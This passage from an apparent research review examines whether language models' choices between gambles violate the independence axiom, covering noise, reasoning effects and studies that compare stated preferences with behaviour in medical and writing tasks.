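Language models can give different answers to the same question, and this randomness can look like a violation of independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite earlier work showing that noise can produce the common-ratio effect even in an expected utility maximizer. For example, suppose this agent picks a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 in 88% of trials. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four. Under a standard model of noisy choice, the agent picks the safer gamble only 62% of the time. If a tester asks each question once, the agent will show the common-ratio pattern about 33% of the time and the reverse pattern only 7%. A tester can avoid mistaking noise for a violation by comparing the most frequent answers, or by turning the randomness off, as Tak and colleagues did.

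Even an agent that reliably makes the Allais choices may satisfy independence. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) points out that one can read the pattern either as a violation of independence or, following Levi, as a sign of incomplete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked for only "A" or "B", which does not distinguish the two readings. A tester could instead repeat each choice with a small bonus added to one option. If the model merely cannot compare L1 and L2, a small bonus on either should not make it choose that option every time.

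Helzner's own experiment measures how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow expected utility when sorting insurance claims and betting on Ellsberg-style urns, as their answers become more random. The method assumes that the models maximize expected utility with some noise, so it cannot show whether a model violates independence or some other axiom.

### Whether violations shrink

Violations of independence seem to become rarer as models become more capable, especially when they reason before answering. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that researchers found in GPT-3 the human bias towards sure outcomes, which the Allais choices illustrate. Later measurements found weaker biases in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o. When Tak and colleagues let a small model, Qwen3-4B, reason first, it switched between a sure amount and a gamble almost exactly where the two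 had equal expected value, and its estimated weighting of probabilities was close to linear.

An agent that always maximizes expected money satisfies independence for gambles over money. But these models may be treating such gambles as arithmetic problems, which would fit the apparent effect of mathematical training. If so, they might still make the Allais choices when the outcomes involve lives or their own tasks.

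Two other results from Tak and colleagues show that the pattern is limited. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, and its estimated weighting became strongly convex, a more extreme version of Rhoda's. Without such a prompt, it usually preferred a known 50% chance of winning to a bet with unknown odds. If it preferred the known chance whichever colour won, it would violate the sure-thing principle, but it might still satisfy independence for known probabilities, as a maxmin agent does.

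### From answers to behaviour

A model's answers about gambles would matter most if they predicted what it does in its work. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility just over 60% of the time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes in its literature review that language models' stated preferences often differ from their behaviour.

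In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical problems. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then estimated the costs of each kind of error that best explained the decisions. The decisions were partly consistent with minimizing expected cost, but the models described their own trade-offs poorly.

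This method would not expose Rhoda either. In any one problem, she would rule the condition out below one probability, diagnose it above another and defer in between. The method can fit any two such cut-offs by adjusting how bad a missed case and a deferral are relative to a false alarm.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models write better when the work serves an outcome they prefer. They estimated utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the estimation. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. In each of 8,400 pairs, one text was written for an outcome the model ranked high and the other for one it ranked low. Blinded judges chose the text written for the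 high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is no better than chance. Texts written under an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could improve their work.

Each task was a single piece of writing, and the promised outcomes involved no gambles between prizes. Zhou and Ackerman's result therefore casts doubt on predictions from stated preferences but does not test independence. In a long task with several risky choices, an agent's behaviour would also depend on how it plans. If a tester built the Independence Money Pump into such a task, an agent that refused the fee and kept the million could be resolute, or it could be an expected utility maximizer that values the million highly. An agent that refused the fee and later swapped could be naive, or it could be an expected utility maximizer that likes the gamble. Only paying the fee would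 be clear evidence against expected utility maximization, provided the agent understood the offers and paid reliably.
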